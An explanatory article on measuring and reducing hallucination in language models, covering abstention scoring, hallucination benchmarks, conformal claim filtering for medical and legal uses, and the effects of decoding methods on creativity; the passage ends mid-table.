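OpenAI examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. "I don't know" might still earn only a 3 or 4 there because it is unhelpful, while a "fair" answer containing hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

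Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column shows what each would score if one point were deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini because it guessed more, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly. They then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. With those instructions, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's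 20.2%.

### A stated price for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and state the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. The $pt$ terms cancel, leaving $p > t$. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

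| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if the answer is 80% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. The Nature version has the correct figure.)

The threshold for the same question can depend on where the model is used. Suppose someone asks what is making a 58-year-old man feverish and confused, and the model assigns a 60% probability to a viral brain infection. In a hospital tool with a threshold of 0.9, diagnosing the infection would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3.0, on average, while "I don't know" would score zero. The model should therefore say that it can't tell, and could suggest tests that would help. In a brainstorming session for a television drama, the threshold could be zero.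 The same answer would score 0.6 on average, so the model should offer the idea.

The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, so the idea is old. The proposal is new mainly because it states the penalty in the model's instructions and has developers add it to the benchmarks they already use instead of creating separate hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues call scoring with a stated penalty an "open rubric". It lets one model do well at every threshold, whereas an unstated penalty favors whichever model happens to guess at the right rate.

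They tested it in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice and judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. In the table below, the right and wrong percentages come from questions with no stated rule, and the wrong percentages are calculated from the published scores.

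| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. The check raised every score when the scoring included a stated penalty for wrong answers.

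Stating the penalty helped even without the check. It raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models did adjust to the stakes, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

### AA-Omniscience in autumn 2026

One widely used test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalizes guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, released it in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. One sample question asks which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. The answer is Faulkner County. Models answer from memory, without search, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly.

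The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. That is the rule above with a threshold of 0.5. The company also reports a hallucination rate, with an unusual denominator:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not answered}}$$

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an abstention. Artificial Analysis published the following rates in two posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Effort is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

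| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly. This rate can be much higher than the share of all questions a model gets wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the test, with 79% of questions right and a main score of 67, so it must have gotten about 12% of all questions wrong, or one in eight. Its hallucination rate is still about 57%, because those wrong answers are divided by the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly.

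A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much either. Before the revision, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a main score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. A model that answered 96 of 100 questions correctly and the other four wrongly would have a rate of 100%. People choosing a model for a clinic or a law office should look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

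A reported hallucination rate can depend more on the choice of measure than on the choice of model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 51%. OpenAI's launch announcement gave 4.2%, which the company lowered to 2% the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

Results for health and law are less detailed. The current breakdown compares models within each field but does not give their hallucination rates. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best main score in law and Grok 4 the best in health, which suggests that a model's overall rank is a poor guide to either field. Artificial Analysis also runs a version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages embellishment, but a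 model that writes "I could not find authority for this point" may fail a requirement and also earn no credit.

The Kalai proposal is to include penalties in the scores that developers compete on, and this has partly happened. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's main ranking and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. The weights were 8% and 4% in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

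Those weights are enough to discourage some guesses. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest earns 6 points for accuracy and 5 for never hallucinating, or 11 in total. If it guesses on ten of the remaining forty and gets five right, its accuracy rises to 65%, but its hallucination rate becomes 5 out of 35, so its total falls to about 10.8. The same guesses would have raised its score if only accuracy counted.

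### Training a model to abstain

Developers can use the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many questions and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rewarding only right answers teaches the model to guess, for the same reason that a test scored this way does. If wrong answers are penalized, the model gets a higher reward on average by abstaining than by guessing whenever its chance of being right is below the threshold.

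Another approach is to reward accurate statements of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI cites, concerns training models to reason about their uncertainty. One standard reward for this purpose has the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer, then subtracts the squared distance between $q$ and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average loss is

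$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The average loss is smallest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its actual chance of being right, $p$. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average if it states 70% and 0.25 if it states 90%, so exaggerating lowers its reward. A hospital could then choose a cut-off and hide answers with lower stated confidence, while a writer using the same model could see them all.

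Teaching a model more facts is less dependable. OpenAI cites 2024 work by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

The tendency to guess differs widely between released models. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 points lower. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis found happened without a loss of accuracy. These comparisons are between whole models, so they don't show how much of the drop came from rewarding abstention.

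### Misjudged confidence and lost answers

A threshold works only if the model can accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Kalai and the other researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Overconfidence lowers scores sharply at a high threshold. If a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 75% of the time, it will answer those questions at a threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of 1.5 points on each.

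Comparing two answers avoids relying on the model's stated confidence, and the results above suggest that it works fairly well. But it can't catch an error the model makes consistently. If a model recommends tetracycline to a pregnant patient in both answers, the check will pass the recommendation.

A model that abstains also withholds some right answers, though the experiments suggest that most of the answers it withholds are wrong. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, it answered an extra 5.8% of the questions correctly and an extra 55.9% incorrectly, so only about 9% of its additional guesses were right. The share was higher, between a fifth and a third, for the answers that the consistency check removed from the four larger models.

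A doctor considering possible diagnoses might well want to hear about one with a one-in-three chance, provided the model labels it as a possibility. A scoring scheme with only right, wrong and "I don't know" gives no credit for such an answer. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation and lists other ways to express doubt, such as hedging, leaving out uncertain details or asking a question. For example, a model that doesn't know an exact date does better to answer "sometime in autumn" than to invent one.

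Abstention is harder to apply to long answers. The paper's framework can treat a biography with one false sentence as an error, but the model would then withhold many answers that are mostly correct. If a model makes independent errors in 2% of its claims, a forty-claim answer is more likely than not to contain at least one. At a threshold of 0.5, the model should withhold the whole answer, even though about 39 of the claims are correct on average. Removing only the doubtful claims would keep most of the answer.

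Stories have no right answer, so a threshold of zero removes the penalty for invention but doesn't reward good or varied ideas. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, any statement absent from the source documents counts as a hallucination, which would include every new plot. The 2025 paper defines errors more flexibly and says that confident falsehoods are appropriate when a user asks for fiction. It also cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

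Someone also has to set the threshold, and users rarely do. A hospital can include one in the instructions sent with every question, but a general chatbot has to infer it from the request, sometimes in the middle of a story. For example, if a novelist stops to ask how long a real tenant has to appeal, the chatbot should apply a high threshold to that answer and none to the next scene. Kalai and colleagues tested their thresholds only on short factual questions, so we can't tell from their results whether training a model under heavy penalties would make its fiction more cautious even when the penalty is set to zero.

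## Removing doubtful claims to meet a chosen error rate

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting an answer's doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer. In their method, conformal factuality, a developer chooses how often an answer may still contain an error, and the software deletes enough claims to meet that target. The name comes from conformal prediction, an older statistical technique that turns each of a model's guesses into a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate.

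### Finding the cut-off

The software splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for the splitting. Their most promising scores came from having GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers supported each claim. People then label each claim in a sample of answers, called the calibration set, as correct or false.

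Suppose a hospital wants a tool for drug questions and accepts that 10% of the tool's answers will contain a false claim. Its pharmacists label the claims in 99 answers. The tool will keep only claims that score above some cut-off. For each answer, the hospital finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are correct, and this becomes the answer's score. If an answer has correct claims at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 and a false one at 0.62, its score is 0.62, since any lower cut-off would keep the false claim. An answer with no false claims scores zero.

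The hospital sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration answers, $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is 100 × 0.9, or 90. Say the 90th smallest score is 0.75. The tool then applies that cut-off to a new answer about the diabetes drug metformin. (The confidence scores and cut-offs in this example are made up.)

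| Claim | Confidence | True? | Kept at 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin treats type 2 diabetes | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| It can cause nausea and diarrhea | 0.93 | Yes | Yes |
| Taking it with food helps to prevent this | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term use can lower vitamin B12 | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| It is safe in severe kidney disease | 0.58 | No | No |

The filter deleted the dangerous claim about kidneys but couldn't correct it, so the patient still doesn't learn that metformin is unsuitable in severe kidney disease. The filter also deleted a true and useful warning about vitamin B12.

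A stricter target removes more:

| Permitted failure rate | Score used as the cut-off | Cut-off | Claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80th smallest | 0.60 | 4 |
| 10% | 90th smallest | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5% | 95th smallest | 0.90 | 2 |
| 1% | 99th smallest | 0.97 | 1 |

For an error rate below 1%, the formula requires the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which does not exist. The hospital would have to label more answers or delete everything.

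### What the guarantee covers

The new answer also has a score, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 calibration scores. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the filter removes every false claim. The chance of an error-free answer is therefore at least 90%, even if the confidence scores are poor, although the filter then deletes more claims.

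The error rate is an average over all questions. Suppose 80% of the hospital's questions concern adults and 20% concern children's doses, and the filtered answers are error-free 95% of the time for adults but only 70% for children. The average is 90%, so the tool meets its target even though three in ten of its answers about children contain an error. If children's questions later rise to half of the total, the average falls to 82.5%.

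Real data show the same pattern. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a single cut-off to medical answers, aiming to leave 80% of them error-free. The cut-off left 84% of answers error-free in the group with the lowest risk of false claims, but only 73% in the group with the highest. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used conformal prediction to produce sets of possible answers to clinical questions, with a target of 90% of sets containing the correct answer. One model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, met the target overall but missed it for infectious diseases.

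The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital usually has only one. If it keeps using the same 99 answers, the true rate could easily be three percentage points above or below 90%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that people can easily overlook the guarantee's dependence on large calibration sets or repeated recalibration.

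Nor does the guarantee distinguish a wrong dose from a wrong publication date, so it can't replace grading clinical errors by severity.

### How much text survived

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections, and they themselves labelled the claims. For short biographies, the method raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. It removed a smaller fraction of the claims where GPT-4 was already more accurate. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of such answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth.

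Filtering removed more of the claims in medical answers. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5's answers to several thousand health questions with a 90% target. When they scored each claim by how often it recurred, as Mohri and Hashimoto had done, they kept an average of 24% of claims. Learning the best combination of four kinds of score raised this to 39%.

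They also tried fixing how much text to keep and letting the guarantee vary. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", meeting a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee allowed almost all of it to stay. Across the health questions, keeping at least 70% of the claims in most answers required guarantees between 50% and 85%. Readers can at least see the lower figure and decide whether to check further, but a 63% guarantee allows an error in more than one in three answers.

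In this test, GPT-3.5 judged whether each claim was correct by checking it against a reference answer, and another model had written many of those answers. The guarantee therefore covers only agreement with the reference answer, which may be wrong or incomplete.

Noh and colleagues have since kept more of the text on the same collection of health questions. They combine confidence scores from three models and set a separate cut-off for each group of questions. They also multiply the scores of the claims they keep to estimate whether all of them are correct, whereas the earlier methods depend on the highest-scoring false claim. The table shows the share of claims kept.

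| Target for error-free answers | Single cut-off | Cherian and colleagues' method | Noh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

The 2% for a single cut-off is far below the 24% that Cherian and colleagues reported, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two teams scored claims and set cut-offs differently. Even the best method discarded half of the claims at a 90% target. One answer in the collection compares the drugs amitriptyline and alprazolam in 21 claims, 19 of them true, so a perfect filter would delete two.

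Most of these answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and more accurate models should need fewer deletions. OpenAI found no major errors in about 95% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, so if only major errors counted, a permitted failure rate of 10% would require no deletions.

### Uses in medicine and law

A doctor who has to sign a summary may prefer a warning to a deletion. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, calibrate a cut-off in much the same way but flag doubtful sentences instead of removing them. They set a 15% limit on the share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination, and on average stayed within it for each of the five collections they tested, four of them clinical. The software flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinated ones. Meeting the same limit by withholding whole summaries would have meant rejecting 28% to 84% of them.

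Many flags are false alarms. In one published example, the software flagged six of 33 sentences, but only two of the six were unsupported. The share of sentences flagged depends on which model writes the summary. In summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, the software flagged 13.7% of the sentences written by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 but 62.0% of those written by GPT-5, possibly because the checking model rated more of GPT-5's sentences as only partly supported.

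CARE also looks for omissions, which deleting claims can only increase. It highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary. In a trial with 75 reviews by three clinicians, all members of the research team, the clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without the highlights and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Including omissions that only the software highlighted raised the total to 79.0%. The clinicians corrected flagged hallucinations no more often than unflagged ones.

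Legal uses are less advanced, and nobody appears to have published a test of conformal claim removal on legal answers. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) applies conformal methods to predictions of court rulings to decide which cases software may handle without human review. *HalluDetect* (2025) splits a legal chatbot's answers into facts and has a model label each one true, false or unverifiable, but this check has no statistical guarantee.

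Deleting claims could be particularly risky in law, because a legal claim often qualifies the one before it. Suppose an answer states that the Supreme Court adopted the undue burden standard in *Casey* and then that it abandoned the standard in *Dobbs*. If the second claim scores below the cut-off and is deleted, the remaining sentence is true and the answer meets its target, but a lawyer could conclude that the standard still applies.

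### When the questions change

The guarantee holds only while new answers resemble the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered another model's answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. A hospital that switches its tool to a new model would therefore need to label a new set of answers.

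They also replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

Noh and colleagues found the same trade-off on health questions. They calibrated their method on easier questions and tested it on harder ones. With a 90% target, the share of error-free answers in the middle risk group fell to 82%. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the test questions raised that share to 94%, but reduced the share of claims kept from 55% to 27%.

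The drop in coverage can be much larger. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) studies software that predicts kidney disease, not a language model. The software's conformal sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients, but contained it for only 22% to 25% when researchers applied the software to records from a different hospital population. A hospital that regularly labels a few new cases would notice a drop like that quickly, but without fresh labels, the tool would still display 90% coverage.

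### Shorter and blander answers

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found that strict error targets produced many empty answers, and proposed also measuring how many answers contain enough information to resolve the question. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that filtering often makes answers incomplete or unhelpful, and proposes steering the model toward more reliable answers in the first place.

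The claims that survive also tend to be generic. GPT-4's biography of the Venezuelan athlete Roxana Diaz named her event and described her career. After filtering, it said only that she was an athlete who had represented Venezuela in international competitions, including the World Championships. Nothing survived from the biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, a high jumper, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine. Scoring claims by how often they recur favors general ones, because a specific detail is less likely to appear in all of the model's attempts.

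The method is meaningless for fiction because calibration requires someone to label each claim correct or false, and a sentence in which a tenant finds a forged receipt in a flooded flat isn't meant to be true. The filter would delete the plot if the labellers marked every invented event false, and would delete nothing if they accepted them all. The recurrence score would also penalize unusual details. If a model wrote six stories from the same prompt, a landlord and a judge might appear in all of them and the forged receipt in only one, so the receipt would be among the first details removed.

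Since the filter works on finished text, a developer can switch it off for fiction, and the model will write as it did before the filter was added.

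## Three error-reduction methods tested on stories and code

Some remedies, unlike filters, change how the model itself writes, so building one into a general chatbot also affects its stories. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, measured this effect for Chain of Verification, DoLa and retrieval-augmented generation. Only DoLa made models less creative, and only slightly, although the researchers had expected all three to do so.

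### Drafting, checking and revising

In Chain of Verification, a model checks its own draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for politicians born in New York City. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. It then writes a question to check each entry, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It answers Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, and writes a new list without those two.

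The method works because a model can often answer a direct question about a fact that it gets wrong in a longer answer. When Llama 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. The prompts for these questions should leave out the draft, because a model tends to repeat its own mistake when the prompt includes it.

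On short biographies, the best version of the method raised the share of correct facts from 55.9% to 71.4% but reduced the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography therefore had almost four fewer false facts and about 0.5 fewer true ones.

The model relies on its own knowledge to check its answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the model may therefore confirm a wrong answer in specialised fields.

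### Subtracting an early layer's predictions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output determines the next word. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, also uses a prediction from an earlier layer and favors words that became more likely between that layer and the last. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a likely answer at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the later ones.

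For each word $x$, DoLa computes

$$\text{score}(x) = \log q_N(x) - \log q_M(x)$$

where $q_N$ is the last layer's probability and $q_M$ is the early layer's. At every step, the software picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. It discards any word with less than a tenth of the top word's final probability, then turns the remaining scores into probabilities with the softmax. The table uses made-up numbers.

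| Next word | Early layer | Last layer | Last divided by early | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 50% | 50% | 1 | 11% |
| Olympia | 5% | 40% | 8 | 89% |
| Spokane | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | Discarded |

Without the cut-off, "Spokane" would have won easily.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four sizes of the first Llama model. Some of that gain came from fewer refusals. With DoLa, the 33-billion-parameter model answered "I have no comment" 8.2% of the time instead of 38.1%. Its share of truthful answers, which counts refusals as truthful, fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so it gave more false answers than without DoLa.

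DoLa also made the models more likely to repeat earlier sentences, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty for repetition.

### Scoring creativity in code and stories

Banerjee and colleagues used two existing tests that add constraints to a task step by step. One of them, NeoCoder (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*), has 199 easy problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, each with 30 correct human solutions. Lu, Wang and colleagues created the constraints by having GPT-4 solve each problem and then banning one technique it had used, such as a for loop. They repeated this up to five times.

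The convergent score is the share of programs that pass every test and use no banned technique. The divergent score is the average, over all programs, of

$$\frac{|T \setminus H|}{|T|}$$

where $T$ is the set of techniques in the model's program and $H$ is the set that appears in any of the 30 human solutions. If a program uses three techniques and only one of them, recursion, is missing from the human solutions, it scores one-third.

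A program can get a high divergent score without working. As the number of bans increased from zero to five, GPT-4's divergent score rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, while its convergent score fell from 16.2% to zero. Lu and colleagues note that hallucinated code can look highly original when judged by its divergent score.

*CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for fiction. GPT-4 writes a base story of under 500 words, and the model being tested revises it to meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints. A model asked for a story about a dragon might retell one from its training data, but that data is unlikely to contain a story that meets 39 specific constraints.

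The convergent score multiplies coherence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the share of constraints the story meets. A story with a coherence of 0.8 that meets 26 of 39 constraints scores 0.53. For divergent creativity, Banerjee and colleagues used CS4's diversity score, which counts sequences of two, three and four words:

$$\prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{all } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

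"The tenant paid the rent and the tenant paid the bill" has 7 unique word pairs out of 10, 7 unique triples out of 9 and 7 unique four-word sequences out of 8. Its score is 0.70 × 0.78 × 0.88, or about 0.48. Text that never repeats a word pair scores 1.

### Results by method and model

Banerjee and colleagues tested five open-weight models on code and three of them on stories. They ran everything three times at a temperature of 1 and used GPT-5-mini when a test needed a judge. For retrieval, the software added three passages from a collection of programming tutorials, documentation and solutions. They did not try retrieval on stories, which have no obvious collection to search. The table shows how much each method changed the divergent score, as a percentage of the same model's score without the method.

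| Model | Chain of Verification, code | DoLa, code | Retrieval, code | Chain of Verification, stories | DoLa, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% | −3% to +1.5% | +5% to +8% | down to −8% |
| Llama 8B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | down to −5% | +5% to +8% | −3% to −2% |
| Llama 70B | no figure given | −1% to −0.5% | up to +3% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | −0.5% to +1.5% | not tested | not tested |
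| Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −2.5% to +2.5% | about +2% | −3% to −2% |

Convergent scores changed little and in no consistent direction.

The changes in the table are relative, so they are smaller than they look. Banerjee and colleagues don't report the underlying scores, but if a model started at GPT-4's 4.5% on code, a 12.5% increase would raise its score to 5.1%.

The evidence that DoLa reduces creativity in code is weak. For three of the five models, the drop was 1% or less, smaller than many of the changes with retrieval that the paper treats as no effect. The story results are more consistent, since all three models scored higher with Chain of Verification and lower with DoLa.

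Even so, the story scores may not reflect the quality or variety of the ideas. DoLa tends to repeat sentences, which would lower a score based on word sequences even if the plots were just as inventive, and Banerjee and colleagues don't list a repetition penalty among their settings. Chain of Verification made biographies shorter, and shorter texts usually repeat fewer phrases, so some of its gain on stories could come from shorter output.

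Other research also suggests caution about counting word sequences. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers. About 91% of the expressions with the most novel word sequences did not strike these writers as creative. The study measured novelty against training text rather than repetition within a story, but in both cases unusual wording can score well without being good.

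Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the checking questions lead a model to explore more solutions. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done by, for example, comparing the method with a simple request to revise the draft. Lu and colleagues had earlier found that having GPT-3.5 correct its own code improved its convergent score but not its divergent score. The gain from Chain of Verification may therefore depend on the model or on how the checking works.

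The study's largest gap is that it doesn't report factual accuracy for any of these runs. The evidence that Chain of Verification and DoLa reduce errors comes from older models and different tasks. The results therefore can't show how much creativity a model loses for each error it avoids, or whether DoLa made these models more accurate.

### Amplifying the layers linked to creativity

Banerjee and colleagues suspected that DoLa was subtracting something useful for creative work. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activations whether it was about to write a divergent solution. The probes were most accurate on activations from the early layers, whose predictions DoLa often subtracts.

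The researchers then modified DoLa. For each candidate word, the new version adds half the log-probability from each of the five layers most strongly linked to creativity and subtracts half from each of the five least linked. This raised divergent scores for Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent ones. On code, they compared the new version with ordinary DoLa, so some of the gain may only restore what DoLa had removed. On stories, they tested only Llama 8B.

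The probes also had to be trained on output from the same model, since probes trained on Llama's output did not help Qwen-Coder but those trained on its own output did.

Nobody checked whether the modified models made more factual errors. They may have, because *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that creativity and hallucination rely partly on the same components.

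### Measuring accuracy and style together

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did measure both in the same model. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a second model as the judge. If the judge finds no unsupported text, a response earns 1 point plus a reward for good writing. Otherwise, it gets no writing reward and loses points in proportion to the amount of unsupported text, so a response that is 10% unsupported scores −0.1.

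With this training, the share of answers judged to contain a hallucination fell from 3.29% to 1.02% for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on questions with supplied documents. Its creative writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. The true hallucination rate is probably higher than 1.02%, because the judge detected only 65% of the answers containing hallucinations in a separate set labelled by people. The judge also supplied the training rewards, so the model may have learned to make errors that the judge misses. The result is still evidence that a model can improve at creative writing while making fewer detected errors.

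*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that models given a source text often copy it stiffly. In one example, a basketball fan is chatting about Stephen Curry, and the model recites a record set by Curry's brother. Random sampling makes such replies livelier but less faithful to the source.

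Their method, Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), computes two sets of scores for the next word, one with the source text and one with only the conversation. It then blends them:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{score}_{\text{with source}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{score}_{\text{without}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ changes at every word:

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta\, C_{\text{with}}}{C_{\text{without}} + \delta\, C_{\text{with}}}$$

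$C$ measures how confident each prediction is, and $\delta$ grows as the two predictions diverge. If they are equally confident, a $\delta$ of 1 gives them equal weight, while a $\delta$ of 2 gives the source two-thirds of the weight. The source therefore gets more weight when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the model can phrase things more freely when the two agree.

CoDe then reranks the top candidates, favoring words closely related to the source. In one example, the model's own knowledge suggests that Michael Jordan played 14 seasons, but the source gives 15. The reranking moves "15" to the top. CoDe always picks the top word, so it adds no randomness.

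The table shows results for Llama2-7B-chat on FaithDial, a collection of conversations with supplied facts. Diversity again counts distinct word sequences. The source-use score is higher for replies that draw on the source without copying long passages. Context-aware decoding is an earlier method that makes a model rely more on the source.

| Method | Diversity | Source use without copying | Replies judged faithful |
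|---|---|---|---|
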